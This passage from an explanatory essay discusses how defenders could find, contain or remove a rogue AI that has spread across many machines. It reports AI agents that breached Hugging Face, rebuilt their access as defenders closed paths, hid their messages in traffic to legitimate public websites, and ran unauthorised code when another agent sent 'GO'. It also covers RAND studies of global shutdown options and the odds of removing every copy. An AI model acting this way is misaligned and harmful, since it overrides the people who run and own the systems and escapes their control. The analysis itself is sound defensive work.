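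The agents in July could also react to what defenders did. They changed tactics in hours or days, while Conficker's creators needed weeks to write a new version. When OpenAI rebuilt the service the agents had been using to exchange messages, they found another way to communicate within three days. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* describes how they found new routes and rebuilt their access whenever Hugging Face's defenders closed one path. Noze adds that they did not set up their own server for sending commands. They used public websites that companies have legitimate reasons to visit, so blocking traffic to suspicious addresses would not have stopped them.

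Even so, Hugging Face got them out by closing the flaws they had used, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing the stolen credentials. Defenders who know which machines are affected can wipe them and start again instead of having to keep outwitting the intruder, so an AI's ability to adapt helps it most on machines that nobody is examining.

Defenders can also use AI. Hugging Face used it to reconstruct the attack in hours, rather than the usual days, from more than 17,000 recorded events. The commercial models it tried first refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. Open-weight models would be the hardest to recall if they went rogue, but they can also help defenders track down rogue AIs.

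Copies of the same model would share some weaknesses. If defenders captured one, they could run it in isolation and test tricks on it thousands of times, and whatever fooled it would probably fool many of the others. The July agents were rather easy to influence. OpenAI describes one that had decided not to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then received the message "GO" from another agent and went ahead. Someone who could send messages to the copies might be able to make them stop, reveal where they were or work against each other.

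The copies might not all cooperate with each other. In July, some agents looked at what the others were doing and declined to take part, and a few disrupted the transfer of private data. Identical copies could still divide into groups with different aims, depending on what each copy had read and been asked to do. This might help defenders, but persuading one group to stop would not stop the rest.

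Defenders could also focus on the machines that run the model. In July the agents had a program running on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, but all of their decisions came from models on OpenAI's computers. When OpenAI turned those off, the agents could no longer make decisions.

Before defenders did any of this, they would have to realise what they were dealing with. RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise asked participants to play senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack. One of their main needs was to find out who or what was behind it, because a government would respond very differently to an attack by another country than to an AI that nobody controlled. RAND told them only in the second round, set about a week later, that AI agents were responsible and were spreading around the world. RAND chose that delay, so it is not a forecast, though a week also passed between the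 end of the attack on Hugging Face and the day OpenAI realised that its own agents were behind it.

### Measures that would reach every machine

If defenders could not find the copies one by one, a government might look for a measure that would affect all of them at once. In 2025 Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research organisation, studied three such measures. Vermeer considered only options that the United States could in theory use alone, at short notice and anywhere in the world.

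The most violent option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the atmosphere. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse strong enough to damage electrical equipment over a very large area. But some computers would survive, especially those with shielding or their own power supply, and people would lose the electricity, communications and hospitals they needed to cope with the emergency. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war. It is hard to think of a rogue AI to which this would be a sensible first response.

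Ladish himself mentioned a global internet shutdown on the podcast. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks with many routes between them and no central switch, so a single country would struggle to turn off all of it. Even a complete shutdown would not stop the AI from running, because a copy with its weights on the machine where it runs can keep working without a connection. The shutdown would prevent that copy from spreading and communicating with other copies, but only until people reconnected the network, and defenders could not send out patches in the meantime.

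The remaining option is to release specialised AI programs to hunt down the rogue AI or compete with it for computing power. These would be more selective than a nuclear weapon, but to work everywhere they would have to get into computers without their owners' permission, spread by themselves and resist the rogue AI's attempts to remove them. The people who released them could end up with a second system they could not recall. Nobody has shown that such a program would work, and a government could hardly start developing one after the emergency had begun.

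Vermeer found that all three responses had uncertain prospects and could cause serious collateral damage, and concluded that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable. This supports the idea that an AI spread across the whole world might be impossible to shut down without unacceptable damage. But the study deliberately left out more local measures, so it isn't evidence that every response would fail. Cloud companies that shut down hijacked GPU servers, and internet providers that isolate infected customers, could do a good deal without affecting every computer on Earth.

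### Removed, contained or permanent

People could stop an escaped AI completely, partly or not at all, and the available evidence differs for each.

Removing every copy is realistic while the copies are on machines that people can list. OpenAI seems to have managed it in July. On unknown machines the arithmetic becomes very unfavourable. Suppose defenders have the same chance p of finding each of n copies, each search is independent of the others and no new copies appear. The chance of finding all of them is

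p^n.

With five copies, defenders have an even chance of stopping them all if their chance of finding and stopping each one is about 87%. With 10,000 copies, that chance has to be about 99.993%, which means missing fewer than one in 14,000. No botnet clean-up has come near that. These figures assume that each copy is found independently, but in real searches one discovery can expose thousands of copies that have the same flaw or use the same server, which could help defenders a great deal. Defenders could also miss a whole group of copies that shared something they had not thought of.

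Defenders would also find it hard to know when they had finished. An AI can stay inactive, or leave its weights on a disk with a small program that starts the model months later. A person could also restart an open-weight model. After a long period of finding nothing, defenders would have to decide whether to stop searching without being certain that nothing was left.

Containment means that some copies survive but defenders keep their number from growing and keep them away from important systems. This is roughly what happened to Conficker. The infected computers remained, but nobody could use them for much. An AI would be harder to contain, because the computers infected by Conficker needed instructions to do any harm, whereas a surviving copy of an AI could decide on its own to attack something. Defenders would have to limit what each copy could reach and keep doing so for years. That is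 expensive, though companies and governments already do much the same against human hackers.

In the worst case, the AI would keep replacing copies that people removed, and only measures such as shutting down the internet could stop it. No AI is known to have done this. It would have to run on hardware nobody was watching, find new security flaws as fast as people fixed the old ones, and spread from each machine before its owner noticed. Botnets persist with much less ability, but mainly because few people have tried very hard to eliminate them.

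For a long time, investigators might not be able to tell whether a rogue AI had been contained or had become permanent. In both cases, they would keep finding copies and the total would stay roughly level. They would find out when defenders grew tired or ran out of money. If the number of copies then began to rise again, the earlier efforts would only have been holding it down.
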